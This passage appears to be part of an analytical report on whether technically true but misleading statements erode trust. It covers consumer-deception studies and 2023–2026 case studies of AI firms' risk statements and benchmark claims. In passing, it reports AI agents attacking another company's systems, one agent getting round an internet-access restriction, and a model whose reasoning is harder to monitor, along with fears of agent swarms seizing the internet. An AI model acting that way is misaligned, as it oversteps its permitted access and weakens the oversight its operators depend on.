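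Another difference is that Darke and Ritchie's participants had encountered a deception, while the students in the follow-up who heard the Taco Bell advertisement had at most a hint that the company was hiding something. People may distrust only the company when they have just a hint, and start to distrust others once they know that someone has deceived them.

Herbst and colleagues distinguish ambiguous signs of dishonesty, such as a fast disclaimer, from unambiguous offences. Ambiguous signs do little harm to trusted companies, but earlier studies cited in the paper found that people forgive an unambiguous offence less readily when it comes from somebody they trusted or a brand they felt close to. Misleading statements are often ambiguous in this sense. A well-regarded company might therefore mislead people for years with few consequences, while an unknown competitor loses customers for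 hurrying through an honest sentence.

These experiments measured willingness to buy, not belief. A student who rejects the headset may believe what Apollo said about the radiation and not want the headset near her head. The difference between fast and normal readings must come from something other than the content, but distrust may not explain all of it.

### From hints to plain statements

Webber's argument depends on listeners continuing to believe what a known misleader asserts while discounting what she only implies. None of the experiments so far tested this, because they measured people's reactions to whole advertisements, which both assert and imply things.

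People can trust a company in one way and distrust it in another. *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust* (Chen, Balabanis and Qin, 2025), a review of 99 studies published from 1998 to 2024, describes shoppers who praised a fast-fashion retailer's clothes and condemned its labour practices. It concludes that distrust is a separate attitude from trust, not just a lack of it, and that a person can hold both toward the same company. Those shoppers were separating the retailer's competence from its integrity, but Webber's listener has to make a finer distinction within the company's honesty, by believing "no heater caught fire in our tests" but refusing to conclude anything from it.

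People can learn to tell what an advertisement states from what it implies, at least for a short time. *Winning the Battle but Losing the War* (Wilson, Darke and Sengupta, 2021) describes a 1977 experiment in which a researcher named Harris taught people to do this. Afterwards they were more inclined to disbelieve the implied claims they read, as Webber recommends, but after a delay the training no longer helped them tell implied claims from stated ones.

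Memory makes the distinction even harder to maintain. Readers of advertisements often remember an implied claim as one stated outright, and they seldom make the opposite mistake. A customer who reads the heater company's sentence in March may recall in June that the company said its heaters were safe to leave on overnight. If a newspaper then reports a fire, she will think the company lied. The company never said that, but she will now distrust its explicit claims too.

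Webber could reply that the mistake is the customer's, but a company that relies on the distinction between lying and misleading to protect its reputation can't count on customers to remember it accurately.

Distrust can also spread from a single claim to the company behind it. Regulators sometimes require a company to run advertisements that correct its earlier deceptive ones. *Intended and Unintended Effects of Corrective Advertising on Beliefs and Evaluations* found in experiments that people who had thought well of the company came to think worse of it but not of the brand, while people who had thought badly of the company came to think worse of the brand but not of the company. So a company with a good reputation risks more than one product's sales when its deception comes out. These experiments, like Darke's, concerned deceptive claims in general.

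An experiment could test Webber's prediction directly. The experimenter would give two groups the same false belief about a heater, one through a lie and the other through a true but misleading sentence, and then reveal the facts. Both groups would next read a plain assertion and a hint from the company that misled them, and a plain assertion from a different company, and say how much they believed each. Johar and Roggeveen (2007), in *Changing False Beliefs from Repeated Advertising*, have already done the hard part by writing matching advertisements that convey the same claim directly or by implication. Their study examined when people believe a refutation, not whether those people then distrust the advertiser.

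### How wary people read

A person who distrusts a speaker may stop listening, or she may read defensively, accepting only the literal content of a statement and searching it for what it leaves out. If many companies practise lawyerly truthfulness, sensible readers should read defensively, so it matters whether wary people manage to do so.

Some evidence suggests that people's wariness is selective. Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson asked more than 400 consumers to judge 20 advertising and sales tactics. According to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), the participants trusted quite a few of the tactics. They thought well of promises to match competitors' prices or give full refunds, and badly of "limited time" offers and comparisons between a product and something unrelated, such as a precious jewel.

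Isaac and Grayson then showed people an advertisement for headphones, after asking some of them to think about why a company might use the tactic it relied on. When the advertisement quoted favourable reviews by industry experts, those who had thought about the tactic liked the advertisement better than a group who had only thought about headphones. When paid actors praised the product instead, thinking about the tactic did not make people like the advertisement better. So thinking about an advertiser's motives doesn't automatically make people cynical. Grayson suggests that people may find price matching more credible because it is easier to verify than, say, whether a celebrity really drinks a certain coffee. This is encouraging for honest companies whose customers can check what they say, but less so for companies that describe something nobody outside can examine.

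Isaac and Grayson's results count against the idea that people distrust everything a marketer does. They don't contradict Darke's, because Darke's experiments tested people who had just encountered a deception, while Isaac and Grayson encouraged participants to keep an open mind. People may judge tactics one by one in ordinary conditions and more crudely after someone has deceived them.

Other researchers have found a cruder distrust even when no one was deceived. In an experiment by Darke, Darren Dahl and Kelley Main, 102 people bought sunglasses at a kiosk where clerks flattered some of them before the sale, some after it and some not at all. Ray reports that the buyers then rated how trustworthy the clerk was, and that Darke took the results to show that people "assume the worst" even when flattery has no obvious motive. A clerk who sincerely admires a customer's choice may therefore be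 distrusted too.

Language Log's *Not so gullible after all* describes an experiment with sentences such as "Don't waste your money". After each one, the word "slogan" or "sentence" flashed on a screen too briefly for participants to notice. Their spending decisions followed the message after "sentence" and went against it after "slogan". Many results about unnoticed cues have proved hard to repeat, so this one is only suggestive. If it holds, people resist a message because of its type before considering whether it is true.

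People who distrust advertisements may still trust anything that doesn't look like one. In the American Marketing Association's *Is Acai Your Next Miracle Weight Loss Berry?* (2022), Anita Rao discusses her study of deceptive advertisements styled as news stories. She found that they brought in many more new visitors than ordinary advertisements did, and that real consumers on the internet were easily persuaded even though they had seen plenty of deceptive advertising.

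Reading carefully protects people from some kinds of misleading statement but makes them more likely to be deceived by others. In *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, Johar found that people who paid close attention to an advertisement were likely to complete an unfinished comparison themselves. For example, a careful reader told that a heater is "safer" may assume this means safer than other heaters, when the company only meant safer than its own previous model. Johar found that only inattentive readers were deceived when a qualification was inconspicuous, such as a footnote saying that the tests lasted two hours.

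Teaching people to spot one trick can also make them miss another. Wilson and colleagues trained people to notice when an advertisement used an endorser without real expertise. Those people were worse than untrained people at noticing a restrictive footnote in the same advertisement. Wilson and colleagues explain that pursuing one goal suppresses others, so a reader who has caught one trick stops looking. Training in general scepticism helped people detect a broader range of tactics without this side effect.

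In another study that Wilson and colleagues cite, people who first ranked a product's features by importance became more sensitive to missing information. Noticing what is missing is the part of defensive reading that people most need against lawyerly truthfulness. A shopper who writes down "safe overnight" before she looks at the heater advertisement will notice that it leaves out overnight use. If she starts with the advertisement, she will mostly think about what is in it.

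Scepticism of this kind is different from carry-over distrust, which leads people to discount an honest company's full answer along with an evasive company's partial one. A sceptic asks what each company has left out and can still believe an honest one. An LSE blog post about the training experiments similarly recommends an open scepticism that tries to find out what is true over a defensive rejection of all advertising.

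### Suspicion, distrust and reasonable inference

Panigyraki and Polyportis (2024), in *Effects of consumer suspicion*, define suspicion as a state in which people consider several possible motives and look for more information before making up their minds, and distrust as a settled negative judgement. They note that many scholars, including Darke and Ritchie, have used the two words interchangeably. The distinction matters for what a company can do next. A suspicious customer will read the full test report if the heater company publishes it, but a distrustful one may assume that the report is another trick. Chen and colleagues describe how suspicion can harden into distrust, as wary people read ambiguous signs as threats and good signs as deceptions, and so keep finding confirmation. If that happens, distrust that began with a company's hints could spread to its plain statements without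 any further deception. Their account is a model built from many studies, though, not a result observed in a single group of people over time.

Carry-over distrust isn't always a mistake. When the press exposes one heater company for misleading customers, people learn something about the others too, since they may all face the same pressure to sell and hire the same advertising agencies. A reader who had thought that one company in five misleads might sensibly raise her estimate to one in three. Her distrust becomes unreasonable if it grows more than the evidence supports, or if it persists despite good evidence that a particular company is honest. Darke and colleagues found that distrust persisted while people examined the second product, which suggests that it was too resistant to evidence, though they didn't measure how much distrust would have been reasonable.

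Large scandals are hard to interpret. Panigyraki and Polyportis mention that Volkswagen left people suspicious by cheating in laboratory emissions tests. If buyers then avoided other German carmakers, they might have been punishing innocent companies, or inferring that carmakers under the same rules were likely to cheat too. The case would also be weak evidence about the effects of misleading people with true statements, since rigging a test is fraud.

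Chen and colleagues report that field research is rare. Of the studies they reviewed, 39.4 per cent were surveys and 32.3 per cent were laboratory experiments, and they rated only about a quarter as high in quality. They also found that 95.5 per cent of the published work concerns Western or developed markets. Panigyraki and Polyportis add that most work on consumer suspicion concerns suspicion of other people, such as salespeople, and that researchers know much less about suspicion of companies.

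Applying findings about advertising to statements about danger is an even bigger step. People expect advertisers to exaggerate, so they may be quicker to generalise from one misleading advertisement to others than from one misleading safety report to others. Or they may generalise more when their safety is at stake, because wrongly believing a company about a fire hazard does more harm than wrongly believing one about a headset. The radiation warning in Herbst and colleagues' experiment was a carefully worded risk statement, but they varied only how fast the announcer read it. An experimenter could keep the speed the same and change the wording, telling one group that studies have not proved the radiation harmless and another that no study has found any harm.

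On present evidence, it is reasonable to expect that when a company is caught deceiving people in its advertising, they will believe other advertisers less for at least a day, even if the company's claims were technically true. Experiments support the effect on other advertisers. The expectation that technical truth won't prevent it rests on the idea that disappointment drives the distrust. It is less certain whether people who were misled by someone's hints also become less likely to believe what she states outright. The best evidence is indirect. People can tell stated claims from implied ones soon after being taught the difference, but they quickly lose that ability and remember hints as statements.

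## How have careful statements by AI firms been read?

AI firms publish most of their statements about risk, so anyone can check what the words literally meant, but it is much harder to establish what a firm believed when it chose them. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made six statements whose meaning depended heavily on a few carefully chosen words. Readers often missed those words, but the public record doesn't prove that any of the firms planned on this.

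### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means the chips and running time needed to train and run AI models.

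Each part of that sentence limits the promise. "Secured to date" fixes the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If it had 100,000 chips then and a million by 2027 (both figures are invented), the promise would cover 20,000 chips, or 2 per cent of the later total. "Over the next four years" sets no schedule, so OpenAI could wait until near the end to provide most of the compute. And OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", a problem it expected many teams to work on. Read strictly, this doesn't guarantee the Superalignment team any compute. But in the summary at the top of the post, OpenAI announced the new team and then promised the 20 per cent "to this effort", which most people would take to mean the team.

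Some coverage kept the limits in OpenAI's compute pledge. Engadget, in *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*, reported that OpenAI would give a new team 20 per cent of its "currently secured compute power". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it hadn't yet bought. The Center for AI Safety, a specialist non-profit, left out more in its newsletter *AISN #14*, which described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

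Less than a year later Sutskever and Leike, the team's leaders, had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, which could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

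The sources were anonymous, but they agreed about the shortfall, and Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began, which matters for judging OpenAI's intentions. Five told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. That would suggest that the promise was sincere but that it then lost its most powerful defender. Another said that the team had always struggled for compute, which makes the promise look weaker from the start.

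None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise as worded. When Kahn published, more than three of the four years remained, and other teams may have been using compute on the same problem. A promise also differs from the heater company's statement about its tests, because a firm that promises sincerely and then changes its priorities has let people down but hasn't misled them in the sense defined here.

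OpenAI didn't reply to Kahn's questions. Two months later, five US senators (2024) wrote to Altman, citing the original post and Kahn's article, and asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators dropped "to date" too, and replaced the control of superintelligence with the much broader subject of AI safety.

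Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. Only readers who already knew about the July 2023 limit would recognise it in the word "had". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported the promise as 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources. Altman also left out the limit in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, writing that "as we said last july" OpenAI would give at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* changed "at least" to "up to".

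Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. He was right that the original post mentioned many teams. But OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, and it had described the Superalignment team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models safe. If the promise now also covers those efforts, OpenAI can fulfil part of it with work it would have done anyway.

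The senators followed Webber's advice and asked OpenAI directly whether it would keep its promise and what steps it was taking to do so. But they asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a number, and Bloomberg's account of the answer includes no figure for the compute used so far. It would have been better to ask how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of that it had since used for superintelligence alignment. Whether OpenAI intended its 2024 wording to mislead is open to dispute, and nothing public shows that its leaders meant to shortchange the team when they made the promise in 2023.

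### Google's "experimental" model

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an "experimental" version without a safety report. In 2023 Google and other firms had promised to publish reports on all significant new public releases. In 2024 Google signed international commitments in Seoul that called for openness about how firms manage risk.

Google's "experimental" label was accurate in that the company was still revising the model. But the public could already use it, so a reader might fairly think the promised report was due. Google said the full documentation would come when the model became generally available, and it published a short summary of the model's testing some weeks after the release. The disagreement was about whether an "experimental" version counts as a public release, so "experimental" is another word whose meaning a firm can settle privately.

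In August 2025 a group of UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google answered that it was honouring them and that the model had been safety tested. The parliamentarians objected to Google using the "experimental" label to postpone a duty; the label had not misled them. Other people may have taken it to mean that the 2023 promise didn't apply yet, but that would be hard to show. This doesn't show that Google intended to mislead anyone, and the strongest complaint against it is that its report was late.

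### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A model saturates a test when it scores too high for the test to measure further improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and people can solve all of the puzzles.

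A model takes the test through a harness, software that connects it to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also saves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize published both sets of scores on launch day, with the cost of each run, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

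| How hard Astra was set to reason | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The 99.9 per cent is a real score, measured by the organisation that built the test. The trouble is that OpenAI printed it beside scores from a different harness. In the launch post's table of results, Astra's 99.9 per cent shares a row with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that it had run Astra with its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't cover how the other models ran, and the post doesn't give the 62.7 per cent.

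On the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol and twice as high as Opus 5. In OpenAI's table, it scored almost thirteen times as high as Sol and more than three times as high as Opus 5. Astra is well ahead either way, so a reader is wrong only about the size of its lead.

OpenAI had a fairer comparison for Sol. In July it had tested Sol with the same two settings and reported 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI called this a threefold improvement, so the starting score must have been higher than 7.8 per cent, and the 38.3 and 7.8 figures can't come from identical tests. On launch day a forum commenter called intenex quoted OpenAI as estimating that Sol would get roughly 30 per cent with the new harness, and called it "extremely misleading" to show 7.8 anyway. If OpenAI published that estimate with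 its results, careful readers could have learned from OpenAI itself that the table's comparison was unfair.

Many readers took the comparison at face value. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it spread widely, and admits that The Next Web, which published the article, had also printed the comparison without mentioning the harness. But others had the full picture within hours. Buntz led with the lower figure in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison gave both scores on his blog in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). The next day, Business Standard wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that the 99.9 per cent "needs a caveat attached to it every time it is quoted". They could all check the claim because ARC Prize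 had run the tests itself, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could check the Superalignment team's chips.

There are good arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness gives an "apples-to-apples comparison" between companies, and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the puzzles with it. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. A customer deciding whether to use Astra may care more about the Provider Adapter score, but a reader comparing Astra with Opus 5 needs scores from the Standard harness, which OpenAI's table used for only two of the three models.

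OpenAI's intent is disputed. Five weeks before the launch, it had openly explained the effect in a post called *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so it seems unlikely that it was trying to hide the difference. But the post also shows that OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered when it placed the three scores side by side. It may have considered its own harness the right test and thought a footnote was enough. According to Constantin, it revised five of its published metrics after the launch, so it was at least willing to make corrections. The evidence fits carelessness or confidence in its own method as well as it fits a wish to exaggerate.

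Some readers inferred more than a big lead. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "welcome to the AGI era", as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone who heard Brockman's remark and then saw a nearly perfect score could easily conclude that Astra had passed an exam for AGI, since the test has AGI in its name. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that saturating it wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and it wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Business Standard notes that OpenAI didn't formally claim this in the launch materials either.

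The corrections could mislead people too. Constantin's headline credits the score to the harness and "not the model", but the harness only lets a model keep its reasoning, and Sol scored far lower than Astra with the same two settings. *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, in Live Science, reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization". But ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter in terms of memory, and OpenAI says that its changes don't specifically target this test. Readers who had learned to distrust the 99.9 per cent score could therefore conclude, on thin evidence, that Astra had been given help specific to the test.

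### A pause with conditions

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents, models that act on computers by themselves, attacked another company's systems. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The term "deployment-focused" limited the pause to training that prepares models for release.

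In September, after another agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader measure. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI's promise to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes letting the model browse the web or execute code.

The sentence has two readings. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI was stopping all training of those models. If it applies to all three activities, OpenAI could keep training them without tool use. The Associated Press ran a headline beginning "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models", and other reports made the same simplification. That headline is correct on the first reading but overstates the pause on the second.

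No evidence has emerged that OpenAI did more training than its announcement allowed. OpenAI also said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The announcement included the qualifiers, so there is no sign that it was meant to mislead; reporters dropped them when they shortened the sentence. Even so, if readers later learn that some training without tools continued during the pause, those who remember the headline will think OpenAI lied, much as people who remember an implied claim as a stated one will accuse the heater company of lying.

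### What Claude "leads"

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Someone who leads a project usually chooses its direction and answers for the result, but by Anthropic's definition, people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic also disclosed that it had used its own models to rate the work, so the 26 per cent figure depends on AI models' judgement of the role AI played.

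Reuters headlined the claim as Claude leading a quarter of the work on Anthropic's next models. The headline is faithful to the statement, but people who read only the headline miss the definition and may think research at Anthropic has become dramatically faster. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

A rough calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of the time the research used to take, Claude now finishes its part instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. The research then takes 74 per cent of its former time, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude's share would have to reach half before this alone could double the pace. In practice Claude's part takes some time, and Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

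Anthropic published both findings and the definition. A company that wanted people to believe in runaway progress could have published only the first finding. There is no evidence of an intent to mislead, though outsiders can't check the ratings. Readers of a report that gave only the 26 per cent figure would have had a true number but a poor idea of what was happening.

### A hedge that told people something

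On 7 August 2026, before it released Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework for grading dangerous capabilities. According to Business Standard, a model at that level can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself.

Lawyers like the phrase "cannot rule out" because later events can hardly prove it false, but it was informative when OpenAI used it about Astra. With its assessment unfinished, OpenAI could have said just as truthfully, "We have not determined that Astra is Critical," and many readers would have thought the model was probably below the threshold. Instead, OpenAI told them to take seriously the possibility that Astra was Critical. It also restricted its internal work with Astra at the time, which gave outsiders a reason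 to think it meant what it said.

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. Within a month, it wrote in the launch post that Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity". The earlier hedge would have understated the danger if staff had already been sure of this, but nothing public suggests that they were. The hedge was useful partly because it was unusual. If OpenAI said the same about every new model, readers would learn nothing from it.

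The launch post is also mixed. In the same post as the lopsided comparison on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI volunteered that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and said it takes the decline seriously. A reader who dismissed the whole post because of the comparison table would have missed this unflattering fact, which OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to mention.

### Did people trust the next statement less?

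There are signs of suspicion, mostly after the Superalignment affair. Kahn wrote that the shortfall called into question "whether other public commitments the company makes should be trusted". The five senators said the public must be able to trust OpenAI's "fidelity to its public promises". On 8 August 2024, about a week after Kwon's letter, The Verge reported in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had also written to Altman, citing a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions" and asking for more information.

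Lawmakers who doubted OpenAI in August 2024 had reasons beyond its one sentence about compute. Around the same time, former employees complained about how it treated internal critics, and Kahn reported that it had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. The actress Scarlett Johansson had also cast doubt on its denial that it had copied her voice. Warren and Trahan were asking mainly about protection for whistleblowers. Some of these concerns involved alleged falsehoods or broken promises rather than misleading words.

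The lawmakers were also suspicious of OpenAI, in the narrow sense that researchers distinguish from distrust. They asked it for more information, which would have been pointless if they had already decided not to believe its answers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI firms' claims, wrote *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on launch day. He complained that enthusiasts had been given early access while sceptics hadn't, and said that this kind of marketing "often turns out to be misleading". Yet he accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, and objected only to the conclusion that it was AGI. This is close to the pattern Webber expects, in which a listener still believes what a speaker asserts but discounts what the speaker implies. However, ARC Prize had confirmed the scores, so Marcus didn't need to rely on OpenAI's word, and his reaction can't show whether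 he would have believed a claim that only OpenAI could check.

None of these reactions shows distrust spreading from one firm to others. The people who lost confidence in OpenAI weren't asked about other firms, and the parliamentarians who criticised Google were complaining about Google's own conduct. No survey measured trust in any of the three firms just before and after one of these statements, so there is no direct evidence that a careful statement made the public more suspicious of the next one. Journalists and politicians are also poor stand-ins for the public, since doubting companies is part of their job.

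A researcher could get better evidence from newspaper archives with little effort, by collecting the same outlets' reports on OpenAI's benchmark claims from before and after September 2026 and counting how many mention the harness. If The Next Web's reporters now look for the test conditions in OpenAI's announcements, they have become more careful readers of that firm. If they also look for them in Google's and Anthropic's announcements, the caution has spread, though having its footnotes checked does an honest firm very little harm.

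## Is public suspicion of AI firms' risk statements a loss or a safeguard?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the companies that build AI. This distrust does harm if it leads them to ignore a true warning, but it can also protect them from believing an empty reassurance.

### What the polls measure

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, interviewed 3,270 in May. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September, after several people at AI firms had publicly warned about their own technology. The table gives the share of people who expressed at least some trust. The wording of Gallup's question comes from Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026).

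| Survey | What people rated | At least some trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | Their confidence "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 33% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May 2026 | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026 | Their trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% |

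These figures don't show that trust fell between February and September, because the pollsters asked about different groups. Gallup asked about "businesses", which include every bank and shop that uses a chatbot, while Quinnipiac asked only about the people who run AI companies. The answer scales also differed, with five steps in Pew's and four in Quinnipiac's.

Polls that repeat a question show the trend better, and it is fairly flat. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59 per cent of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the companies. Gallup (2025) found that trust in businesses rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in May 2025, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported a fall to 27 per cent a year later. Trust fell most among people aged 18 to 29, from 30 to 20 per cent.

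None of the three pollsters asked whether people believe what AI companies say about safety. People can believe an incident report from a company they think is reckless, or dismiss warnings as advertising even when they think the company is careful. The polls also can't separate trust in what companies state outright from trust in what they imply.

The polls also can't show that misleading statements caused the distrust, and the timing doesn't suggest it. Fortune reported on OpenAI's missing computing power before Pew's first survey in August 2024, so any effect was already present in that survey. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its promised safety report between Pew's two surveys, and confidence in companies didn't change. The fall in trust that Gallup measured came before the summer's incidents and the launch of Astra.

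The fall in trust also has other explanations. Among the young adults whose trust fell most, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in the same year. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a survey of 2,064 adults in May, found that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. A 22-year-old who expects AI to take her job has reason to distrust the companies building it even if they have never misled anybody. Many people will also never have seen the firms' statements about risk. Fewer than half of Pew's respondents had heard a lot about AI, and fewer still will have read the footnotes to a table of test scores.

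Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes public suspicion of AI to an older and broader distrust. When an investor complained in August 2026 that his warnings had turned Americans against AI, he replied that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). In his view, ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry, and always suspect them of plotting something. This explanation is convenient for a company whose own statements are in question, though Amodei added that AI companies deserve criticism for not yet delivering the benefits they promised.

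### What people use firms' statements for

Suspicion does most harm when a firm knows something that other people need to act on. Suppose an AI firm discovers that its unreleased model can break into software that many hospitals use, and tells them to update it within a month. A manager who takes the warning as a boast about the model does nothing, and his hospital is exposed when criminals get hold of a similar model. He may ignore the warning even if the firm has never raised a false alarm, because he thinks it profits from being feared.

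Incident reports have a different audience, mostly regulators and engineers at other firms who want to avoid the same accident. If readers assume that every incident was worse than the firm admits, an honest report harms the firm as much as a partial one would and earns it no credit. The firm then has less reason to report the next incident fully.

Reassurance matters most in an emergency. Imagine that during a cyberattack, a rumour spreads that a widely used AI model has been leaking its users' passwords. The firm checks, finds that only one old version is affected, and says so. If people believe the firm, they will stop using that version. If they don't, some will shut down systems that work, including ones they are using to respond to the attack. Others may ignore everything the firm says and keep using the old version.

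Firms also listen to one another. A firm deciding whether to pause a dangerous kind of training needs to know whether its rival has really paused. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would gain 4 if both paused, lose 6 if it paused while the rival secretly carried on, and gain nothing if it carried on. If *p* is the chance that the rival has paused, pausing is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.6. A firm that gives its rival's announcement a 0.5 chance of being true will therefore carry on. So even if both firms are telling the truth, they may abandon a pause they both wanted because neither trusts the other enough.

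Suspicion does much less harm when people have time to check and the firm is only reassuring them that its product is fine. A customer who doubts that a heater is safe overnight and turns it off at bedtime loses only a little warmth.

### The warnings of September 2026

The most prominent warning so far came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially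 do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed that firms give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that firms in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that his proposal did not mean halting training.

Other leading developers accepted the warning. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Their agreement is some evidence that the warning was accurate, since they can see whether AI is speeding up AI research at their own companies, and a rival could have embarrassed Anthropic by denying it. But it is much weaker evidence if, as critics suspect, all the big firms would benefit from the same rules.

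Some people outside the firms also took the warning seriously. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto took Amodei's "words and worries at face value", arguing that a reader can find weaknesses in the plan without doubting its author. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *The AI safety debate*, published in The Indian Express, he called it an "open secret" that the companies' work could kill everyone and demanded an indefinite international moratorium.

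The sceptics had several grounds:

- **Advertising.** Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic already has a marketing department, and "It is called 'existential risk.'"
- **Protection from competitors.** The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that costly rules would crush new companies and leave the established ones in charge. It also pointed to personal and financial ties between Anthropic and METR, the testing organisation that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator.
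- **An earlier false alarm.** In June, when Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause, the blogger behind *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) recalled that the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now seems harmless. He also thought a pause would suit a company whose revenue would keep coming in.
- **Conduct.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", meaning that Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to investors.

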